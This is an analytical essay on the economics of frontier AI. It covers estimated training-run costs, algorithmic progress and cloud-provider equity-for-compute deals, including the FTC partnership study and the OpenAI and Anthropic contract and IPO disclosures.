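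Vipra and Myers West took most of these figures from other sources. The GPT-3 range is from *Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute*, an April 2023 article by Appenzeller, Bornstein and Casado for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The GPT-4 figure is from a public Google Colab notebook, an online page of runnable code, for which Vipra and Myers West name no individual author. They cite no source for the $100 million, reasoning only that developers need compute for trial and error. The GDP projection is from a June 2023 blog post by Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, and covers only the final training run.

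OpenAI has not published an itemised bill for either model, so anyone who wants a figure has to estimate it.

### From operations to dollars

The usual starting point is the number of operations in the run, which depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data. The rest is division and multiplication:

Chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (effective FLOP per second per chip × 3,600)

Cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

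A chip's effective speed is well below its data-sheet speed because it spends much of its time waiting for data. An H100 can in theory perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, but a well-run training job might achieve 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 40 percent.

A hypothetical training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is roughly the size that outside researchers estimate for GPT-4. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, it would take 5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 13.9 million chip-hours. On 10,000 chips, the run would take 58 days.

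The hourly price of a chip is harder to determine. Saari and Wu quote $98 an hour for H100s from a hyperscaler and $34 from a neocloud. If these are prices for an eight-chip server, they come to $12.25 and $4.25 per chip. Large developers pay much less. Epoch AI assumes $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour in its estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value as better ones come out. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charge each run for the value its chips lose while it lasts. They assume that hardware depreciates by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28 percent in the first year, which gives this approximation:

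Cost ≈ value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

An eight-chip H100 server cost $300,000 to $400,000 in 2023, according to Vipra and Myers West. The midpoint of that range, plus the 23 percent that Cottier and colleagues add for networking, comes to about $54,000 per chip.

| How the developer gets its chips | Cost per chip-hour | Cost of the hypothetical run |
|---|---|---|
| Rents from a hyperscaler at the price Saari and Wu quote | $12.25 | $170 million |
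| Rents from a neocloud at the price Saari and Wu quote | $4.25 | $59 million |
| Rents at about the rate Epoch AI assumes for Grok 4 | $2.00 | $28 million |
| Owns them, by the method of Cottier and colleagues | $1.98 | $27.5 million, before electricity |

The same run can therefore cost $170 million or $28 million, and an estimate that doesn't state its price per chip-hour is close to useless. The hyperscaler price matters mostly to small customers. A start-up that needs one server for a week may well pay it, but a company that wants 10,000 chips for two months will negotiate.

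Owning looks cheap in the table only because the method spreads the purchase price over the chips' life. Finishing the hypothetical run in 90 days would take about 6,400 chips, which would cost around $350 million to buy. Cottier and colleagues found a larger gap for GPT-4, about $800 million to acquire the hardware against $40 million for the run itself. They consider the purchase price the better guide to the capital barrier a newcomer faces. A newcomer can avoid that barrier by renting, but then it depends on a cloud company, as AI Now argues.

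### How the 2023 figures have held up

OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-3 for the amount at the low end of the range. The training took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. An A100, the GPU Nvidia launched in 2020, would need about 280,000 hours for these at its theoretical maximum speed, which no training run sustains. At $2 an hour, that comes to $560,000. The upper end is close to a 2020 estimate from the cloud provider Lambda. Meyer (2024) recalls in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that Lambda suggested the model had cost over $4 million. Lambda assumed the older V100 chip and a much lower effective speed.

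Cottier and colleagues later estimated the hardware cost of GPT-3's entire development at $4 million. They assume that development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run, so the run itself would have cost about $1 million to $3.3 million. This falls within AI Now's range, but that range is wide enough to include almost any plausible estimate.

The GPT-4 figures have proved fairly accurate. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost $40 million by the ownership method. They found that using cloud prices gives results about twice as high on average, so $50 million is a reasonable middle figure. They put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. For the four models they examined in detail, research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of total development costs, including equity. Adding staff takes GPT-4's total well past $100 million.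 Vipra and Myers West were right about the total, although they mentioned only the trial runs.

Heim's GDP projection extrapolates a trend, and its arithmetic was sound. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), based on 41 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive at release. Starting from $40 million in 2023, that rate would take the cost past US GDP in about 2038. The post's title, *This Can't Go On(?)*, suggests Heim saw the result as a reason to expect the trend to break.

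Growth in training costs seems to have slowed. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, which works out at a doubling every year. At 2.4-fold annual growth, it would have risen more than eighteenfold. Cottier and colleagues expected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027, and with a few weeks to go, the record in the database is less than half of that. If the cost keeps doubling every year, it will pass today's GDP in the early 2040s, though that date isn't a serious forecast either.

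Grok 4, released in July 2025, probably had the most expensive training run with a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It got the same cost from rental prices as from depreciation plus electricity, but both calculations use the same number of hours. Their agreement therefore supports the hourly price but not the number of hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements.

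Developers have become more secretive about their largest training runs, so the true record cost may be higher. Cottier and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Anthropic's later disclosures suggest a lower figure.

### The final run and the rest of the bill

Before the final run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Cottier and colleagues tried to include this work with a multiplier of 1.2 to 4, which now looks too low. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

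OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of it. The share was 22.6 percent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 percent of $216 million at Z.ai. Total spending was therefore between four and ten times the cost of the final runs. These ratios are not quite comparable with the older multiplier, which counts operations for a single model, because they count dollars for a whole company, including research that may never lead to a product. A dollar also buys fewer operations in experiments than in final runs, because chips sit idle between experimental jobs.

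The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 percent of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, for which Denain and Wu give a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to around 12 percent, similar to the other two.

Some people have drawn odd conclusions about DeepSeek by confusing the cost of the final training run with the full cost of developing a model. In December 2024, this Chinese developer published a technical report that put the training cost of its V3 model at $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. The hours cover pretraining (in which the model learns to predict text), an extension to let it handle longer documents, and a little further training at the end.

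DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and hardware purchases. The $2 rent was notional, since DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, or 256 servers. At 2023 prices for H100 servers, the servers would have cost roughly $77 million to $102 million. The figure also predates R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025 and needed more training on top of V3.

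The figure is believable for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The pretraining hours DeepSeek reported imply that each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a little slower than in the hypothetical run above.

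The fair comparison for DeepSeek's final run is another final run, such as GPT-4's, which cost $40 million, about seven times as much. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on compute to develop V3. That is still far less than OpenAI's $5 billion, but OpenAI's total covered many models and a lot of other research.

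Inference adds to these costs. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. A newcomer has to pay for training before it has anything to sell, whereas its inference bill grows with the number of customers, who also bring in revenue.

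### Whether a competitor needs a larger model

Vipra and Myers West accepted in 2023 that data quality and training methods matter, but argued that anyone who wanted to compete in large-scale AI would have to build "larger models than the current state of the art". If they were right, the cost of competing would rise with every new model, and only the richest companies could continue to afford it.

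Anthropic published evidence against this on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many took far fewer and that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

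At the speed in the example, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. The real cost could be higher, because much of the training of recent models is reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Denain and Wu assume that this training runs at 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed in one part of their article and at 1 to 10 percent in another. At 10 percent, the same number of operations would cost about four times as much.

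xAI passed 10²⁶ operations with Grok 3 in February 2025, the first model in its data that Epoch AI estimates to have done so. Anthropic was therefore advancing the frontier in 2026 with smaller runs than one that a competitor had finished a year or more earlier. As a general rule, then, the 2023 claim is false.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and they may be the models that matter most. In a forum thread (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Anthropic also has an interest in the disclosure, because it helps the company's case for a lower regulatory threshold. California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models that their AI safety laws cover, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had been calling since June for a threshold ten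 times lower.

Data on OpenAI's models support the same conclusion. Kaplan compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better), and by Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. It gives GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model at release, a much better loss of 0.876 but a score of only 137. OpenAI got more from additional reinforcement learning on a model like GPT-4o than from building a bigger one.

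Size still helps when developers apply the same methods to models of different sizes. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is more expensive than Opus 5.5 and is built on a larger pretrained model, but its advantage is fairly small, with a score of 179.4 against 177.4.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms across the industry cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score about sixfold each year. They put models and benchmarks on a single scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same tests. At that rate, a capability that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations one year takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ the next, and the cost of the $28 million run falls to under $5 million.

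This is higher than most earlier estimates. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, three of those estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. The essay cautions against relying on their agreement, because two of them concern training and the other concerns inference, where most of the gain comes from distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). It considers both training estimates misleading.

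Small developers may also benefit less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little or nothing in small training runs and help only in large ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If many improvements work this way, algorithmic progress lowers costs most for the companies that already spend the most, and a sixfold average is a poor guide to what a start-up can expect.

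The evidence would have supported Vipra and Myers West better if they had written that competitors need more compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025 (cited in Epoch AI's work on the AI laboratories' share of the world's compute).

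A training run of 10²⁶ operations at $139 million would be about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's bill for that quarter. Many companies can now afford a single run of this size, but almost none can any longer afford the research programme needed to learn how to make it worthwhile.

### Leading and following

A company that follows the frontier can skip a lot of that research. Denain and Wu list several ways. Sometimes the company only needs to know that something is possible. It can also pick up ideas from publications and rumours, train on the output of a leading model, or study that model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it.

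The growth rates above allow a rough estimate of how much a follower saves. Suppose that each year the cost of the leader's final training run doubles and the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls sixfold. A follower one year behind then pays 1/(2 × 6), or about 8 percent, of the leader's current cost. A follower six months behind pays about 29 percent. The calculation assumes that the follower learns everything the leader knew at that earlier point and can use it at a smaller scale. If Davidson is right about scale, the estimate somewhat overstates the saving.

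The accounts of real followers give mixed evidence. If followers save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute than of OpenAI's. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai hardly does. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them.

Companies that follow the frontier developers have smaller total budgets. MiniMax's $141 million over a year is less than 3 percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and a company can raise that much from investors without Microsoft or Google. Many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have entered the market in roughly this way. But MiniMax used only cloud services for its research, so a company that avoids frontier costs can still depend on rented compute.

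AI Now's argument from training costs is therefore much stronger for companies that want to lead the field than for those that only want to take part. A company that wants the best model in the world needs billions of dollars a year, and very few can find that much without a large technology company as investor or supplier. Building a good model six months or a year later takes perhaps a few hundred million dollars, or less for a company as skilled as DeepSeek was.

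### University compute

Universities mostly can't afford to train models even close to the frontier. Vipra and Myers West report that the largest academic model of recent years used 1 percent of the compute of the largest industry model. They took the figure from *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, a then-unpublished study by Besiroglu and colleagues.

One percent of the hypothetical run is 2 × 10²³ operations, or about 139,000 chip-hours. At the neocloud price, this costs $590,000, which a university could pay out of a large grant. The experiments would be harder to fund. If the final run were a tenth of the total, as at OpenAI, the project would need about $6 million for compute alone, and the resulting model would be trained with a hundredth of the operations used for one from 2023.

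Governments have tried to narrow the gap. In 2023 the British government planned to spend £100 million on compute, enough for roughly 2,300 H100s at that year's server prices, and the United States was developing a National AI Research Resource to give academics access to computing power. Amazon announced $35 billion for data centres in Virginia the same year. Vipra and Myers West object that the original American proposal would have amounted to one or a few licensing contracts with the large cloud companies. Public money would then have paid those companies for academics' computing time.

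Better algorithms help universities too, since they lower the cost of any given result. But a researcher who can afford only small runs may test a method, see no benefit and drop it, even though it would have helped at a thousand times the scale. Academics can study the largest models without training them if the developer publishes the weights, and much academic work now does this. But the companies still decide what academics can examine, which is close to what Whittaker warned about in 2021.

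## Contracts that exchange equity and cloud credits for computing commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic got much of the money for their early compute bills from the companies that sell compute. Each also promised to spend heavily on its investors' clouds. Critics of Big Tech see these contracts as proof that the developers are less independent than they look. Common Wealth calls OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite" and says the cloud companies and Nvidia can "double dip" when a start-up they invested in spends that money on the chips and services they sell.

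### How the exchange works

The cloud company agrees to invest cash, cloud credits or both in the developer. In return it gets shares, notes convertible into shares, or a right to part of the developer's revenue or profit. The developer also promises to spend a minimum amount on the investor's cloud over several years. It pays as it uses the machines, and if it spends less than it promised, it may have to pay the difference.

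A hypothetical cloud company pays $4 billion in cash for shares in a developer. The developer spends $3 billion of it on the investor's cloud, and the investor spends $1.8 billion on electricity, staff and hardware to serve the developer. The investor has paid out $5.8 billion and received $3 billion, so its net outlay is $2.8 billion. It books the $3 billion as revenue and holds shares that would have cost anyone else $4 billion.

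The $1.2 billion difference is the profit on the cloud services. The investor gains it only if the developer would otherwise have bought from someone else and the investor has machines to spare. During a shortage, the investor could have sold the same computing time to other customers for $3 billion, so the deal in effect costs it the full $4 billion. AI chips have been scarce for most of the period in which companies signed these deals, which suggests that the investors mainly wanted something else, such as a stake in a growing company or a reliable long-term customer.

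If the hypothetical investor gave $1 billion in cash and $3 billion in credits for its own cloud, its net outlay would still be $2.8 billion once the developer had used all the credits. But credits make the price of the shares harder to judge. If the cloud company values them at list prices, and a customer of that size would normally pay half as much, the developer has received cash and credits worth $2.5 billion for shares that the press will report as costing $4 billion. Part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was in credits, according to Common Wealth.

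Cloud companies also give small promotional credits to thousands of start-ups, which typically give up no shares and make no promise to spend more later. Common Wealth object that such credits steer start-ups and academics towards building on the large companies' models. That may be so, but when the credits run out, a start-up can leave without breaking a contract, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic.

Statistics about investment in start-ups can obscure this difference. Common Wealth reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, or about $18 billion. Microsoft's $10 billion commitment to OpenAI, together with Amazon's first $4 billion and Google's $2.55 billion for Anthropic, adds up to $16.55 billion. Nearly all of the $18 billion therefore seems to come from deals with two developers, and it shows very little about how other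 start-ups raise money.

### What the Federal Trade Commission learned

The best evidence on the terms of these contracts comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. FTC staff asked the companies for the agreements, the reasons behind them and their practical effects, such as on product releases. They also asked for the companies' analyses of competition, their views on competition for inputs, and any information they had given other governments.

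The companies supplied documents until September 2024, and the FTC published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on 17 January 2025. In an accompanying blog post, the FTC put the investments at more than $20 billion. The individual figures, all from public sources, are $13.75 billion for Microsoft, $8 billion for Amazon and $2.55 billion for Google, which total $24.3 billion.

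Public figures for the spending commitments are less precise. OpenAI had promised Microsoft "billions", and Anthropic had promised at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google. Amazon's second $4 billion investment came with a further commitment of unknown size. Excluding that investment and its commitment, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $7 billion with two companies that had promised it $6.55 billion, so the hypothetical developer above, which returns three-quarters of the money, is a fairly mild case.

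The deals gave the investors financial rights. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, while Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. More than one partnership also gave the cloud company a share of the developer's revenue, including, according to press reports, revenue from the developer's own API, the interface through which other companies pay to use a model. In internal documents, some of the five companies discussed whether the cloud company might eventually buy the developer outright, though others disliked the idea.

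Rights of consultation and control varied more. At least one cloud company's executives could advise the developer, and at least one cloud company was entitled to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and before that one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. In at least one partnership, the models on the partner's cloud had to be as good as those the developer sold directly, so the developer couldn't release a better model to its own customers first. Exclusivity sometimes favoured the developer too, as when Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer that nobody else could use, at least for a while.

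FTC staff found a good deal of evidence that the investments and the cloud commitments were connected. One company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated them, but in the documents several companies seemed to treat them as linked, and one cloud company listed the large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another thought it was taking little risk because, if the developer failed, it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself. That is sensible if one developer fails, but there may be nobody to rent them to if demand for AI falls everywhere.

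The cloud companies also learned a lot from their partners, gaining access to models and development methods. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Engineers from one partner could work inside the other. Developers gave feedback on the design of the cloud companies' AI chips. One cloud company wanted to make sure that a leading developer wasn't training only on a competitor's chips. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

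### What the redactions hide

FTC staff had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out names, prices and the size of discounts. They often wrote only that "at least one partnership" contained a term, which could mean one, two or all three of the partnerships studied. The published text mostly doesn't show whether the strictest terms were Microsoft's, though a reader might guess so because its exclusive deal with OpenAI was public.

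The missing details make it harder to judge whether these deals cause harm. One cloud company complained in an internal document that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, and that steep discounts were "driving hoarding behavior". The FTC redacted the discount and did not name the customers, so the public can't tell whether they were the partner developers. Staff also found that some partners' discounts were much larger than those the cloud companies advertise. But Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some AI machines for a three-year commitment. Staff did not study what other large customers negotiated privately, so a partner's discount might be a special favour or just the usual price for a very large order.

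### Three possible harms and two dissents

In section 5 of their study, FTC staff list three areas to watch. The deals could affect who gets compute and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers whose products compete with their own.

For the first, staff had at least one document, from 2023, in which a cloud company admitted that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. This shows a shortage but not that the partnership caused it, and staff did not know whether the situation had changed since.

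The evidence on switching is better, because the contracts contain the spending commitments and exclusive terms. The technical evidence is uneven. A developer that leaves Amazon's Trainium chips has to rewrite some code. Staff also suggest that OpenAI took at least 17 months to move to Microsoft's Azure cloud, because a change to its public code in December 2020 was labelled "move to azure". But that code was for GPT-2, an old model that OpenAI had already released and had no urgent need to move.

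The cloud companies did receive their partners' financial results, customer numbers and technical methods, so the concern about information is partly justified. Staff presented less evidence of how the companies used it. One respondent mentioned the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research, and another expected to learn how to refine models more quickly than it could alone. A developer might well accept this in exchange for the investment, but it is hard to see how it could compete on equal terms with an investor that knows how many customers it has.

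FTC staff used "could" and "might" throughout. They said that the study was not a formal legal or economic analysis and that effects on competition were beyond its scope. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was less cautious in the press release, saying the study showed how such deals "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

All five FTC commissioners voted to publish the report, but the two Republicans rejected section 5. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) valued the description of the contracts and the material from company documents. He objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and advised readers to skip section 5 or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He still wanted the FTC to stop large companies from blunting a competitive threat by controlling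 AI developers.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him on section 5. She thought the study left "no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI products and markets. She added a concern that contracts between companies might restrict what users can say or see.

The dissenters' criticism of the method seems fair. FTC staff heard only from the parties to the deals, and showing that rivals were harmed would require evidence from those rivals. This criticism does not affect the rest of the study, and AI Now's claim about dependence relies more on the contract terms than on the speculation. Competition authorities have also examined some of the same partnerships as possible mergers, which is a separate legal question.

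### Whether the deals fund rivals

The cloud companies can reasonably reply that OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that compete with their investors' own, and that without the investments there might be two fewer competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that the new wave of AI favoured entrants like OpenAI over incumbents like Microsoft, as Common Wealth recounts. Ferguson wrote that AI may be the most significant challenge to Big Tech's dominance since those firms achieved it. One of the five companies in the FTC study believed that few developers could surpass the best models of the time, and that partnerships were an important way to get the computing power to do so.

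The strength of this reply depends on what would have happened without the deals. FTC staff wrote that the cloud companies were by far the two developers' largest sources of money and compute in 2024, so it isn't obvious that anyone else would have funded them. But executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. If they acted on that, the deal added one competitor and weakened another. A different document, however, describes the partnership as a bridge until the cloud partner's own model was competitive. All three cloud companies develop models, and Anthropic's models have become serious rivals to Google's. The deals have probably produced more competition in models than there would have been without them, though they have also tied the new competitors to the old companies.

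### OpenAI after its restructuring

Most of the terms the FTC studied have since changed. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft received 27 percent of the shares and gave up part of its exclusivity, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). This also clarified the size of Microsoft's stake, which Common Wealth had put at 49 percent, while FTC staff knew of no public disclosure of the actual figure.

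In return for some of this freedom, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Bulios' *OpenAI's IPO century* treats that promise as a sign that OpenAI had become more dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI itself seems to have been worried. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO* quotes a document for investors in which OpenAI warned that its business could be harmed if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, or if OpenAI failed to find other partners.

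According to Sacra, Amazon put $50 billion into an OpenAI funding round that stood at $110 billion in February 2026 and closed at $122 billion on 31 March, with Nvidia and Microsoft also taking part. After the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that Microsoft kept an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and that Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" API, which handles each request without remembering earlier ones (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft also took a share of the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

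Two months later, on 27 April, the companies loosened the terms again. According to the blog Suzuki Shoten, OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud, Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue until 2030 with a cap. Most of the exclusivity that worried FTC staff in 2025 was gone 15 months after they published their concerns.

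Nvidia is a slightly different kind of investor because it sells chips mostly to companies that rent them out. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. If OpenAI rents those systems from a cloud company, the money returns to Nvidia when the cloud company buys its chips. Nvidia also finances some neoclouds directly. Such a deal costs a chip seller less than it costs a cloud company, because chips tend to have a higher profit margin than cloud services. If serving the hypothetical developer's $3 billion of orders had cost $900 million instead of $1.8 billion, the investor's net outlay would have been $1.9 billion.

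PitchBook (2026) put OpenAI's infrastructure obligations in April at over $1.15 trillion, spread over seven suppliers. The largest were Broadcom at $350 billion, Oracle at $300 billion, Microsoft at $250 billion and Amazon at $138 billion. The seven amounts add up to about $1.25 trillion. The extra $100 billion matches both the amount listed for Nvidia and the investment Nvidia had announced. Nvidia's commitment to OpenAI seems to have been counted as OpenAI's commitment to Nvidia, which is an easy mistake to make with deals like these.

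### Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders

Anthropic's contracts are now much better documented because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A year earlier, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow, alongside a commitment by Anthropic to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*). By October, Amazon reported that it had invested $18 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google's parent has pledged up to $40 billion, some of which depends on Anthropic's performance, according to Catenaa.

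*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimum amounts that Anthropic must spend with the three hyperscalers.

| Investor | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum spending | Period | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $40 billion pledged | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Catenaa; Sean |
| Amazon | $18 billion invested | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | EconoTimes; Sean |
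| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion pledged in 2025 | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | AllMind; Sean |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum it promised Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. The Microsoft contract is a little more flexible, because Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

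Anthropic's suppliers own a large share of the company, mostly without voting rights. After the share sale, Amazon had 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon would have 23.8 percent if it converted all its notes. A group of suppliers that includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and an arm of TSMC also agreed to buy new shares alongside Google, for $26 billion in all. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" hold mainly non-voting stock. The founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board.

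Any influence the suppliers have over Anthropic must therefore come mostly through contracts and money. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which gives Anthropic a strong incentive to sell more without Google needing a board seat. The Broadcom notes are a loan from a supplier rather than an investment, and they cover chip rent. The 9 percent interest is added to the debt, which would double in about eight years if Anthropic repaid nothing.

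Amazon has so far gained far more from the rise in Anthropic's shares than from any profit on the computing Anthropic has bought. Its early notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the offering price as $83, about 40 and 16 times those prices.

### How circular the spending is

Circular spending is a problem for investors if a supplier's sales depend on its own money. The revenue is real because the cloud company has provided the service, but it is weak evidence that anyone else wants AI, and it could disappear at the same time as the value of the shares.

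One test of this is whether the developer's customers pay enough to cover its compute bill. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, so its customers' payments could have covered the whole compute bill without help from investors. It still made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, connects the loss with computing that Anthropic bought at short notice. The commitments have also outgrown the investments. The two were about equal in 2023, but Amazon's $110 billion contract is now six times what Amazon has invested, so Anthropic will have to find most of that money elsewhere.

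OpenAI fails the same test, at least on spring figures. PitchBook put its revenue at roughly $2 billion a month in April, or $24 billion a year, and its president expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even if OpenAI spent all its revenue on compute, investors or lenders would have to pay for about half, unless revenue grew very fast during the year. Those investors include Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. "Circular" is therefore a partly accurate description of OpenAI, though too simple for the whole industry.

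Anthropic's position could also get worse. By November it had total compute and infrastructure commitments of $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year of the end of September. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Its $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments could cover these commitments for nearly two years at that rate without any revenue, but after that it would need its customers to stay.

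### One supplier or several

Anthropic now buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller cloud companies. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, it also pays SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029 unless either side cancels it. OpenAI has gone from one cloud company to at least four. Having more suppliers makes the two developers less dependent in some decisions but not in others.

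Having several suppliers helps a developer that wants new capacity, because no single company can stop it from training its next model. OpenAI probably could not have got the April 2026 terms from Microsoft if it had had no other supplier to turn to.

When a developer commits to buy capacity in advance, each additional supplier adds another obligation. If Anthropic moved work from Amazon's Trainium chips to Google's TPUs next year, it would have to adapt its code and would still owe Amazon the minimum. Sean calculates that the three hyperscalers' minimums come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly, which is half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

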